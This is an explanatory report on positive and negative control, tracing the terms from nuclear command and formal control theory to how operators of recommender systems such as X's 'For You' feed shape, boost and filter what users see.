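# Positive and negative control over algorithmic systems

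## Where does the distinction come from, and to what is it applied?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, such as the posts or videos in a social network feed. A decision system is software that decides or proposes outcomes for people, such as whether an applicant gets a loan or a benefit. The operator of either system is the organisation that runs it and can change its settings, training or rules.

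Positive control over an algorithmic system is the operator's ability to make a specified behaviour or result happen when they want it, and negative control is the ability to prevent one. A video platform needs positive control to show an evacuation notice to people in a flooded town, and negative control to keep footage of a murder from being seen. An operator can have one without the other. The question is whether the operators of present-day systems still have both, or whether they can mostly only block and remove what they do not want.

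The two terms come from the command of nuclear weapons, where a failure of either kind could be a catastrophe.

### The always/never dilemma

A government with nuclear weapons wants them to work every time its leaders order a strike, and never to go off otherwise. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem and set it out in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. He restated it with Giles David Arceneaux in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). Steps towards one of these goals tend to set back the other. If leaders let field commanders fire without asking, they can respond to an attack faster, but fewer people are in a position to prevent a mistaken launch. Requiring leaders to approve every movement of a warhead guards against such mistakes, but an enemy strike might destroy the weapons before the approvals are complete.

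"Never" covers more than one danger. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, follows Feaver in distinguishing accidental use, which results from sloppy handling or faulty design, from unauthorised use, in which someone deliberately fires without permission. That person may be pursuing a private aim, or may be a loyal officer about to lose a battle. Better engineering helps prevent accidents but does much less to stop such an officer.

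In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, the political scientist Vipin Narang (2019) argues that a state has to balance positive and negative control in answering Feaver's problem (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications). The balance shows most clearly when no central order can arrive, because the leaders are dead or communications are cut. A state that favours negative control builds a force that will "fail safe", meaning that nothing happens without a central order, while a state that favours positive control builds one that will "fail deadly", meaning that the people holding the weapons can still fire them.

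Jordan Seng, writing in 1997 about the arsenals of minor nuclear states, preferred the terms "positive control" and "negative control" to Feaver's vocabulary of command styles. Arceneaux grants that Seng's terms bring out the tension between the centre and the units in the field, but finds them "hardly intuitive". The two also differ over how much the dilemma covers. Seng separated it from the choices of whether only the centre can launch and how far to write procedures in advance instead of leaving commanders room for judgement. Arceneaux includes both choices because leaders make them to deal with the dilemma.

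### Devices for "never" and for "always"

The best-known device on the "never" side is the permissive action link, a coded lock inside the weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code and allows only a few tries. Narang points out that such locks only delay use, since even modern ones can be bypassed, though with difficulty. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the American directive on the safety, security and control of these weapons, to "prevent" an event likewise means to minimise its possibility, without absolute assurance that it won't happen.

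Other safeguards are rules about people, such as the two-person concept, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon in a position to tamper with it. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-104* (2013) allows one member of a team of more than two to go out of sight into a lavatory inside the guarded zone, provided that the lavatory gives no access to the weapon and the others know where their colleague is and why. A state can also keep the parts of its weapons in different places. India has done this, as Arceneaux describes, with civilian agencies holding the nuclear components and the military holding the delivery vehicles.

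The "always" side depends first on messages getting through. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, kept an airborne command post flying from February 1961 in case an attack destroyed its headquarters in Nebraska, according to the historian William Burr (2010). The second method is advance delegation, in which leaders give away some authority before a crisis. Burr traces a programme of this kind to the Eisenhower administration and ranks it among the most sensitive official secrets of the period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains instructions for a commander who cannot reach the Joint Chiefs after a nuclear attack on the United States, but the government has still not declassified what the commander could then do.

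A device that strengthens one kind of control can look like sabotage of the other. Arceneaux reports that the United States tried to share protective technology with Pakistan, but Pakistani fears that American locks would disable the arsenal held back its adoption. In the American force, too, the "never" safeguards were for years weaker than the public supposed. Burr quotes Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot, who recalled that, contrary to what films showed, the aircraft had no electronic interlock to stop a crew from arming and dropping its bombs, so the safeguard was the crew's integrity.

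### Assertive and delegative command

States combine these devices in different proportions, and Feaver calls the two extremes assertive and delegative command. Under assertive command, which leans towards "never", political leaders keep both the decision and the weapons under central control, often with locks and separated parts. Under delegative command, which leans towards "always", officers further down have complete, usable weapons. Command counts as delegative if these officers are able to fire the weapons, even if they lack the authority to do so.

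Narang objects that this sorts states into two groups when they really differ in when they hand over the ability to use the weapon. Every state does so at some point, because somebody in the field has to fire it. The United States did so in peacetime for much of its Cold War force. Crews of British missile submarines still carry everything they need to launch. China, as far as outsiders can tell, waits until late in a war, perhaps until after an enemy has struck. Pakistan probably falls in between, keeping tight central control in peacetime and abruptly handing it over once Indian forces mobilise. Much of this is inference, since states guard their command arrangements closely and hardly ever leave their peacetime posture.

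Arceneaux and Feaver adopted the idea and named the middle case conditional control. It has its own dangers, because the handover happens when everyone is least sure of what is going on. An opponent who sees warheads leaving storage may think an attack is being prepared. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, places Russia in this group because it keeps warheads apart from its ballistic missiles in peacetime and would probably bring them together and remove the coded locks early in a crisis. Arceneaux judges assertive command the least risky of the three for escalation, but a state that chooses it runs a greater risk of failing to retaliate when attacked.

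### A worked example

The two kinds of control trade off against each other. For example, if a weapon's only lock opens for 99% of valid orders and stops 90% of unauthorised attempts, then 1% of valid orders fail and 10% of unauthorised attempts succeed.

If three locks must all open, and each works or fails independently of the others, the weapon carries out 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 of its orders, or about 97%. An intruder gets past all three in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of attempts, or 0.1%. Compared with a single lock, the leaders give up two percentage points of positive control and cut successful intrusions by a factor of a hundred. With *n* locks, the figures are 0.99ⁿ and 0.1ⁿ.

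A designer could put three locks in a row, so that all three must open to release the weapon. The designer could also require any two of the three, or let any single lock release the weapon, as a backup channel does.

| Arrangement | Valid orders carried out | Unauthorised attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One lock | 99% | 10% |
| Three locks, all must open | about 97% | 0.1% |
| Three locks, any one is enough | 99.9999% | 27.1% |
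| Three locks, any two are enough | 99.97% | 2.8% |

The bottom row beats the single lock in both columns, so a gain in "never" need not reduce "always". The dilemma is most severe for a state with a fixed stock of equipment, while a state that can pay for more equipment can improve both. This fits Narang's observation that few countries can afford anything like the redundancy of the American system, and that the poorer ones may have little choice but to hand over usable weapons early.

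These figures assume, however, that the locks fail independently. If all three are the same make, an intruder who has learned to defeat the first may be able to defeat the other two, and the 0.1% rises back towards 10%. The other column depends on the same assumption, because two spare locks don't help if a single radio link carries the codes for every lock and that link is jammed. The right-hand column gives the risk per attempt, so the yearly risk of an unauthorised detonation also depends on how many people try.

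### Other meanings of "positive control"

Readers who apply these definitions to older documents will soon be confused, because writers have used the pair of terms "with multiple meanings", as Arceneaux puts it. Even Narang writes at one point of leaders ceding positive control to the troops, as if positive control were the mere ability to fire rather than an assurance that the weapons will work when the leaders want them.

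The Strategic Air Command's usage is more distantly related. In 1958 the Air Force worried that a Soviet attack might destroy its bombers on the ground, so it wanted to launch them on warning, even though the warning might be false. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, which a State Department document list dates to 10 March of that year, describes the procedure. Crews would take off, fly to a given point on the route to their targets, and turn back unless they received the "go" word. The Air Force called this "Fail Safe". By late May it had been renamed, and the National Security Council's record refers to it as "now christened 'Positive Control'".

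"Positive control" referred to an arrangement whose most prominent feature was a "never" guarantee that bombers would turn back unless they were told to attack. It was "positive" because an attack required an affirmative order. The arrangement also had an "always" half, which the Air Force tested. The "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft in the trials, and the Air Force expected to come close to 100% with better equipment. A communications failure would leave the commander with fewer attackers but would not start a war, because any aircraft that missed the message would go home.

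Accounts differ on what the crews were to do at the turning point. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes the bombers circling near the Arctic until they received orders to attack or return. President Eisenhower had asked whether they could wait in the air, and the Joint Chiefs liked the idea. But the war plans already required most aircraft to fly to the limit of their range, and the Chiefs told the Council that only a small percentage of the force could circle. The rule for most crews in 1958 was therefore to turn back. Burr's later account of the first airborne alert test, which began that September, describes bombers that stayed in their orbits unless they received a "go" code, so the circling version may come partly from those flights.

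The two senses of "positive control" lead to opposite conclusions about intercontinental missiles. Burr remarks that such missiles could not have a "positive control" system, since nobody can recall one after launch. In Narang's sense, the Minuteman missile had a high degree of positive control, because crews could launch it within seconds of an order.

Present-day American documents add further uses. The Department of Defense directive defines "positive measures" as any deliberate procedures, safeguards or design features that keep the weapons safe, secure and under control, and three of the four standards they serve begin with the word "prevent". The same directive covers both sides of the dilemma with the term "use control", which means measures that allow authorised use and prevent or delay unauthorised use. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, even lists the permissive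 action link, the standard example of negative control, under "positive control material". Narang's main sense, in which positive control serves "always" and negative control serves "never", is the one that carries over to software.

### How the United States measures "always"

The United States quantifies its ability to carry out a launch order. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines the June 2020 instruction that requires the armed services to test their nuclear weapons and report the results to Strategic Command, the successor to the Strategic Air Command. Peter Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute, a research group that obtained the instruction through a freedom of information request.

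The instruction defines the reliability of command and control procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid launch message and then take every action needed to commit the weapon within the time allowed. That time runs from when the message is sent to when the weapon is released, and includes decoding, authentication and operating the coded locks. A lock that sticks therefore lowers the reliability, as in the worked example. Where they can, the services are to begin each test flight with a practice message so that the test covers the whole sequence.

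The instruction also sets a pass mark for one link in the chain, the radio connection that lets aircraft launch the land-based missiles if the underground control centres are lost. The services grade how well this connection has worked over the past twelve months. At 99% the grade is green, or fully satisfactory, and below 96% it is red. These thresholds do not show how often the complete chain, from message to launch, would work. The values for the complete chain are secret.

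The more serious gap is that planners leave the reliability of command procedures out of their estimates of whether a weapon will reach its target. They multiply only the probabilities that the weapon survives until launch, that the weapon system works, that it gets through the enemy's defences, and that it does not hit high ground on the way. The services report the reliability of command procedures only so that Strategic Command can spot deficiencies and trends. Hayes illustrates the effect with invented figures. If the weapon system works 90% of the time, and crews receive and act on a valid order 85% of the time, the chance that both go right is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, but planners would still use 90%.

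The calculation also assumes a valid and properly issued order, so it does not account for orders that should never have been issued. Each service chooses its own method for calculating the command figure, such as a moving or cumulative average, which makes the figures for missiles and submarines hard to compare or combine. Hayes fears that such numbers give commanders false confidence and could make a president readier to use the weapons. On this evidence, the first fear is reasonable, but the second is conjecture, because the document does not show how presidents use the figures or whether they see them, and Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020.

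Some of what the calculation omits may be impossible to measure. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that in 27 months he had never lost contact with the nuclear force, and that he could not really explain why the system worked so well. But that was in peacetime. Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, argued in 1987 that in a nuclear war the connection would come and go from minute to minute as aircraft moved out of range, batteries ran down and explosions disturbed the atmosphere, so no single probability could describe it. Crews would have to improvise, and Hayes sees no way to rehearse that in peacetime, because realistic improvisation would undermine the authentication procedures that guard against an unauthorised launch.

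## What are the two kinds of control over an algorithm, and is the difference real?

Hardly any operator has complete control of either kind, so the definitions have to allow for degrees. An operator has negative control over a behaviour if some available action keeps its probability below a stated level, and positive control over a result if some available action raises its probability above a stated level. In both cases, the action must impose no more of a burden than the operator will accept. In symbols, let P(X | a) be the probability of X when the operator takes action a, and let C be the greatest burden the operator will accept. Negative control over X at level ε means that some available action a, with a burden of at most C, gives P(X | a) < ε. Positive control over X at level p means that some such action gives P(X | a) > p.

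Without the cost limit, every operator would have perfect negative control over everything on its platform, because it could always switch the platform off to keep people from seeing, say, a murder video. The degree of control also depends on which result is considered. A video platform may be able to show an evacuation notice to 95% of the people in a flooded town who open the app. This is control over placement, meaning what the platform shows to whom. The platform may have hardly any control over the downstream result of whether those people then leave their homes.

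Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, also treat control as a matter of degree. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where reliability can be a number, as when engineers require a machine to run within its limits 95% of the time. They exclude goals that come about without anyone acting, so humanity does not control the sunrise. This seems too strict for negative control, since an operator with a working filter still has negative control on a day when nobody uploads a murder video. But the exclusion shows why it is also useful to know the probability of the result if the operator does nothing. If 97% of users would have seen the cup final anyway, an operator who promises that 97% will see it is promising no more than would happen without any action.

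An action counts as available here only if the operator can pick it out in advance. Some selection of videos would probably persuade a given person to get vaccinated, but the operator does not know which, so showing that selection is not an available action. Philosophers disagree about cases like this, and Mandelkern describes two conflicting intuitions. The first is that people are able to do only what they control, and the second is that anyone who does a thing has shown the ability to do it. Someone who happens to draw the ace of spades from a shuffled pack was able to draw it according to the second intuition but not the first. The first sets a stricter test, which is the useful one for operators.

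*Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) defines a graded measure of this kind for recommenders, although it describes the power of users. The paper calls an item "ρ reachable" if some action open to the user, such as changing a few ratings, raises its probability of being recommended above ρ. Suppose a recommender shows its top-scoring item 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random among 1,000 others. If the user can push an item to the top, its highest attainable probability is 90%. Otherwise it is 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000, which is due to chance and not to the user. To isolate the user's influence, the paper divides the highest attainable probability by the probability without any deliberate action, and calls the ratio "lift".

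An operator's version of the measure would use the platform's settings instead of the user's ratings, and it would cover many more actions because the operator can change the scoring model itself. Curmei and colleagues prove that, for one common type of model, a designer can make every item reachable without losing predictive accuracy if users can rate enough sufficiently varied items. Other qualities, such as stability, may still suffer. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) compares two recommenders, and the one with higher reachability was less stable. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the result somewhat resembles the always/never dilemma, since a system that people can easily move towards a chosen item may also move when nobody wants it to.

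### Preventing X and bringing about not-X

One objection to the distinction is that preventing X is the same as bringing about not-X. If an action keeps the probability that a murder video appears in a feed below 1%, it also keeps the probability of a feed without the video above 99%. Negative control over X at level ε is therefore positive control over not-X at level 1 − ε, so the two kinds of control seem to be the same ability.

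This is logically correct, but it ignores that an operator who achieves "not-X" has settled almost nothing about what the user will see. Suppose an operator must choose ten of 1,000 videos for a user. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets. Banning one video still leaves 99% of them, while requiring one exact set rules out all the others.

| Instruction | Sets of ten that satisfy it |
|---|---|
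| Leave out one named video | 99% |
| Include at least one of 100 named videos | about 65% |
| Leave out all of 100 named videos | about 35% |
| Include one named video | 1% |
| Show exactly these ten videos | 1 in 2.6 × 10²³ |

The objection is partly right, as the rows about 100 videos show. If those 100 are the local news, a random set is more likely to satisfy a demand for some local news than a ban on all of it. How demanding an instruction is depends on how many possibilities it rules out, not on whether it is worded as a ban or a demand. Bans usually rule out few possibilities, while requests for a particular result usually rule out nearly all of them.

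The count also doesn't measure difficulty. An operator who knows which ten videos to show can pin them to the top of the feed by listing ten numbers. The count matters when the operator can't pin videos and must reach the wanted set by banning everything else. That takes 990 bans, and after the first 500, about 2.5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of ten remain. Blocking amounts to positive control only if the operator can identify and block every alternative, and on a platform where people upload new videos every minute, there are always more to block.

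An operator can get around this problem with a single rule that admits only videos on an approved list. If the list has ten videos and there are ten places to fill, the operator has positive control over placement by purely negative means. But the recommender then has nothing left to choose. The operator must also know what to put on the list, and nobody can confidently draw up a list that will produce a downstream result such as a calmer user. If only two outcomes are possible, as when a bank must either grant or refuse a loan, negative control also gives positive control, because blocking one outcome produces the other.

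### Bad things and good things

Programmers have long distinguished between what a program must never do and what it must eventually do. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that have it. A safety property forbids some "bad thing", such as two processes using a shared resource at the same time. Any violation happens at an identifiable point in the run, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires some "good thing", such as an answer to every request. However long a run has gone without it, the run could still continue in a way that satisfies the property.

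So a finite record can refute a safety property but never a liveness property. One screenshot of a banned video proves that the ban failed. But if the operator promises that every user will eventually see a fair range of opinions, no log of past recommendations can prove the promise broken, because the missing opinions could still appear later.

A ban stays in the same class when it is rephrased. "The operator brings about a feed in which the video never appears" is still a safety property, because a single appearance violates it. The ban's negation, that the video appears at some point, is a liveness property as long as the video can still appear. Alpern and Schneider state that neither class is closed under complement, so the negation of a safety property need not be a safety property.

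A program that does nothing can satisfy many safety properties. In *Session 9 Liveness*, Lamport describes an algorithm in which no process ever uses the shared resource, so two can never use it at once. A blank screen likewise complies with every ban on content. Useful specifications therefore tend to need both a safety requirement and a liveness requirement, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a feed during a flood, the specification might be that no rumours appear before the official notice, and that the notice eventually appears.

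This distinction matches positive and negative control only loosely. A requirement that something good happen becomes a safety property once it has a deadline. If every resident must see the notice within ten minutes, and one hasn't when the time is up, the requirement has permanently failed, and the log is enough to prove it. Most practical orders have a deadline, if only an implicit one, so much of positive control counts as safety under Alpern and Schneider's definitions. Those definitions also leave out probabilities, and they cover what a program does but not what anyone can make it do.

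### Controllers that can only forbid

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys one version of a control engineering theory that addresses that last question. In this version, a "plant", such as a factory line, produces a sequence of events on its own. A "supervisor" observes the events and can disable some of them, called controllable events. It has no influence over the others, such as a machine breakdown or the loss of a data packet. After each event, the supervisor decides which controllable events may come next, but it cannot choose which of the permitted events will happen.

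The designer begins with a set K of acceptable histories. The supervisor can hold the plant to exactly this set only if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. In symbols, K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄, where L contains every history the plant can produce, K̄ contains the histories in K and all their beginnings, and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. If K fails this condition, there is always a largest part of K that meets it, and a supervisor built on that part interferes no more than necessary. If that part is empty, no supervisor can keep the plant within K by forbidding events.

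Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each doorway is one-way and serves only one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. At first, the supervisor lets either animal leave its room. As soon as the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in instead. This guarantees that the animals never meet. The supervisor can also keep their way home open, but it cannot make either of them go back.

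An operator who has only filters is in much the same position. The feed keeps producing placements, the filters block some of them, and the ranking model selects from the rest.

Reniers and Cai (2024) later added the missing power in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*. Their supervisor can trigger certain "forcible" events, which pre-empt whatever else was about to happen. Some events allow only one kind of intervention. For example, air traffic controllers can make an aircraft land within the next quarter of an hour, but they cannot prevent it from landing eventually. Reniers and Cai prove that neither power can replace the other in general, because a supervisor can meet some specifications only by disabling events and others only by forcing them.

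They also identify an exception. A supervisor that can disable every event can enforce any specification without forcing anything, which is the formal counterpart of the 990 bans. But enforcing a specification in this theory means keeping the plant from doing anything else, and a plant with one permitted event left may do nothing. Blocking every alternative therefore amounts to positive control only over a system that cannot stop. Disabling everything a missile could do except launch does not launch it, but a feed has to fill its places, so if only one video is left, the user gets that one.

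Reniers and Cai give a small example in which forcing is harder to combine than forbidding. A plant is about to produce f₁, f₂ or an unwanted event u. The supervisor can force f₁ or f₂ but cannot disable u. It can comply with a rule that allows only f₁ by forcing f₁, and with a rule that allows only f₂ by forcing f₂. If both rules apply at once, it may force neither event, so it cannot prevent u. By contrast, Ramadge and Wonham show that if a supervisor can enforce each of two sets of bans separately, it can enforce them together, although the plant may then have no permitted events left. In a feed with one place at the top, two authorities can each ban a different video, but they cannot each put their own announcement in that place.

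Forcing also becomes harder when the supervisor observes only part of what happens. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, study a supervisor that must give the same command after any two histories it cannot tell apart. In one of their examples, three histories look the same to the supervisor, but an unwanted event can occur after only one of them. Forcing a single event prevents the unwanted event but also prevents a harmless one after another history. Adding a second event to the command allows that harmless event again but prevents a harmless event after the third history. Tong and Cai show that no command produces exactly the behaviour the designer wanted.

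An operator who cannot tell which users are in the flooded town has the same difficulty. The platform can send the evacuation notice to everyone in the region, displacing whatever people who are not in danger would have watched, or it can send the notice to fewer users and miss some who are in danger. Poor information also makes bans less precise, but a ban removes only the banned events, while forcing an event displaces everything else that could have happened at that moment.

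All of this work treats events as either possible or impossible, so it cannot give the probability levels in the definitions. It also assumes that the designer has a complete model of the plant, and no operator has a complete model of its users. It does establish that the power to forbid and the power to force are separate, and that a controller can have only one of them.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

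No published work appears to apply the nuclear terms "positive control" and "negative control" to recommender systems, so using them here is an analogy, not an established theory. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early governance of new technologies, security between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The idea closest to this report's subject is "Permissive Action Links for AI", which Hatz mentions in connection with rival states sharing safety technology. Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even when the two fields differ greatly, partly because they provide terms for describing the differences precisely.

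Safety engineers have a similar scheme. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to a system in which an AI agent scans chats for signs of terrorist activity. The human controller can fail to act when necessary, for example by leaving an inadequate agent in operation, or can act unnecessarily. These two errors roughly correspond to failures of "always" and "never". The scheme also includes actions that come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time. These categories matter for feeds too, because an evacuation notice can appear after a flood has arrived or stay up for a week after it has receded. When an operator claims positive control over a result, that result should therefore include its timing.

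The comparison with weapons is weakest when nobody does anything. A weapon is idle by default and almost certainly won't go off if everyone leaves it alone, so the devices for "never" have to deal with accidents and intruders but not with inaction. A feed has no idle state, because it must always show something. Blocking a weapon leaves it as it was, but when a filter removes one of ten videos from a feed, the eleventh moves up, and the operator may know little about that video. If 2% of the possible replacements are as bad as the video the filter removed, then 2% of the blocks achieve nothing, assuming that each replacement is equally likely and that no second filter catches the bad ones.

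The other large difference is the number of decisions, since a launch is one event and a big platform makes billions of choices. Suppose a platform fills a billion places in its users' feeds each day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of showing a forbidden video. About 1,000 forbidden videos will then appear every day, and if the failures are independent, the chance that a given day has none is practically zero. Nuclear commanders can at least aim for literally "never", but the operator of a feed has to aim for a low rate and say whether it applies to each placement, each user or each day.

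The same numbers limit what people can supervise. One of Chin and colleagues' conditions for control is that a system has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, and they warn that too many small disturbances at once can overwhelm it. No staff could look at a billion placements a day, so the operator has to act through general rules and settings, which suit some cases better than others.

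The operator can learn from failures more easily than a nuclear command can, because a single failure is seldom a catastrophe and frequent failures give it many chances to find out what went wrong. It can also change a setting for some users and compare the results within days, while no commander can rehearse a nuclear war under realistic conditions. This advantage is greatest for placement, which the platform's logs record, but the logs do not show who left the flooded town.

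## Which controls does the operator of a recommender hold?

Outsiders mostly have to guess which controls the operator of a large feed has. The best-documented case is X (formerly Twitter), which published the code behind its main feed, "For You", in January 2026. A major update followed in May and a much larger one on 13 August. Elon Musk's AI company xAI maintains the code, and programmers and journalists have since studied it in detail.

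### How X assembles a feed

X first gathers candidates, which are posts that might appear in the feed. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide to the May version, describes two main sources. One holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches posts from all other accounts. It turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, this step yields a few thousand candidates.

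A first set of filters then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from a blocked account or contain a muted word. A filter is a rule or classifier that removes an item before the user can see it. Most of these early filters tidy the list or carry out the user's wishes, and have little to do with X's own goals.

Next, a model called Phoenix estimates the probability that the user will take various actions on each remaining post, such as liking, replying to, sharing or reporting it. The May guide lists 15 such actions, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in August. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and xAI adapted it from its language model Grok. Its predictions for a post do not depend on the other candidates.

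X multiplies each probability by a ranking weight, which sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

Score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Several adjustments follow. If one author has many posts among the candidates, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down towards 25%. The multiplier after k earlier posts by the same author is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from followed accounts. Another step separates similar posts.

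X then selects the top 50 posts and runs its main safety filter on them, which removes spam, violence and similar material. The user gets 35 posts, so the filter can remove up to 15 without leaving the user short. Twenty-six of the filter's rules apply only to posts by authors the user doesn't follow. A classifier that catches nearly all spam also catches innocent posts, and hiding an innocent post is a worse mistake when the user has chosen to follow its author.

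In the last step, X inserts items that were not scored with the posts. It puts prompts at the top, suggestions of whom to follow in sixth position, and an occasional survey in twelfth. It also inserts advertisements at this stage, and may reorder the ranked posts to keep an advertisement away from unsuitable content.

Suppose a flood agency posts an evacuation notice. To reach residents who do not follow the agency, the notice has to match their past interests, be predicted to get enough likes and replies, and rank high enough despite the 25% discount on posts from accounts they do not follow. A resident who refreshes the feed within three minutes may still miss it, because X can reuse candidate posts it gathered before the notice existed. Being official may not help either. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2026) found that on Twitter, before it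 became X, accounts with the old verification badge, such as businesses and government officials, received less exposure in the algorithmic feed than unverified or paying accounts. X can avoid all of these obstacles by putting the notice in the slot at the top of the feed.

### What X gave up with hand-engineered features

According to the May guide, X has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. A feature is a piece of information that a model receives. A hand-engineered feature is one that a person chose to calculate because it seemed relevant, such as a post's popularity within a particular community. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, by the newsletter writer helloai, compares the May code with the version Twitter published in 2023, which had hundreds of such features. The older system gave recent posts an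 explicit bonus. Phoenix instead receives the age of each post and learns from users' behaviour how much it matters.

This removes some of the operator's finer controls. An engineer who wanted fresher posts could once raise the recency bonus. Now the preference for recent posts is spread across the model's learned parameters, so there is no single number to change. The engineer can instead retrain the model on different data, train it towards a different target, or add a rule that changes the scores afterwards.

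X has often added rules, such as the discount for strangers. The August code also has a boost for little-known authors and a bonus for posts from friends. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that this release includes SimClusters, an older method of finding posts through communities of users, which helloai had found missing in May. The guide's statement therefore describes Phoenix's inputs better than it describes the whole feed.

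The operator is left with filters, adjustments to scores, such as weights, and the training of the model. These take very different amounts of work to change. X can change the weights while the system is running (nisalrenuja, 2026, *X For You Feed Algorithm*), so it can alter the character of the feed without retraining Phoenix. A new training objective needs a measurable target, enough data on it, and a new round of training.

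X also decides which reactions to learn from. According to Antipov, a complaint affects a post's ranking only if the post appeared in the complainer's home feed. If members of a group chat open a post from a shared link and report it together, their reports should therefore have little effect on its ranking, although they might still influence moderation.

### What a ranking weight means

X withheld its weights until August. In the published weights, a like counts for 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying a post's link 20. The negative weights are much larger in magnitude: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. *X published the real rules of reach*, by the agency Foreground Digital (2026), has a fuller list taken from the code, and Antipov's figures agree with it.

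The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. X added this correction the next day, after many readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also, on average, over a thousand times less likely than likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, and the report subtracts 0.00005 × 234, or about 0.012, which is less than half as much.

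A weight combines how much X values an action with how rare the action is. Copying a link has a high weight partly because few people do it. This makes it hard to infer the operator's priorities from the weights or to compare weights across years. According to NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a reply had 27 times the weight of a repost in 2023. In August 2026 it had five times the weight, but a different model was making the predictions.

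Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, since doubling all of them leaves the order unchanged. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick tracked the "not interested" weight from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72 in December. The larger penalty makes X look stricter, but X had also raised the weight of a like to 0.708 by December, so the number of likes needed to offset one "not interested" fell from about 86 to about 79.

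### Two posts and one weight

Suppose a user has a 12% chance of liking post A and a 2% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 8%. If the operator gives likes and replies a weight of 1 each, A scores 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 and B scores 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, so A comes first. If the operator then doubles the reply weight, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.20, so B comes first. B ranks above A whenever a reply counts for more than one and a third likes.

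| Setting | Post A | Post B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | A |
| Like 1, reply 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | B |
| X's August weights (like 0.5, reply 5) | 0.16 | 0.42 | B |
| August weights, A from a friend and B from a stranger | 0.46 | 0.315 | A |
| Any weights, with a filter on B | unchanged | removed | A |

B gets the same score whether the expected replies are thanks or insults. An operator who raises the reply weight to encourage conversation is using replies as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the wanted result. Facebook used comments in a similar way in 2018. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reproduces a post acknowledging this problem by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing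 ragebait, meaning posts designed to anger them, and that X knew angry replies were bringing users more of it.

X responded in July by raising the reply weight for friends' posts. The code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes it four times as large, though Bier called this a "15x boost". The increase applies only to original posts by people the user follows who also follow the user. In the fourth row of the table, A's score rises to 0.06 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.46, while B keeps 75% of its 0.42 because it is a stranger's post. X can thus favour friends' conversations over strangers' quarrels, but the larger weight also applies when friends quarrel.

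The operator can also use negative weights to put A ahead. With the August weights and both posts from followed accounts, B ranks below A if the user has more than about a 0.6% chance of tapping "not interested" on B and no chance of doing so on A. This helps against posts that people dislike seeing, but much less against posts that they enjoy arguing with.

The operator can also classify posts. Mick reports that X now has labels for posts that solicit replies, and that, according to X's description, the ranking system should not count predicted replies to these posts. With the August weights, B would fall from 0.42 to 0.02. One of the necessary switches is missing from the public code, so the rule may not be in force. X has also written a rule, not turned on, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it has more than seven reposts per 100 likes. X calls this "negativity", but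 a recipe that people want to share could cross the same threshold.

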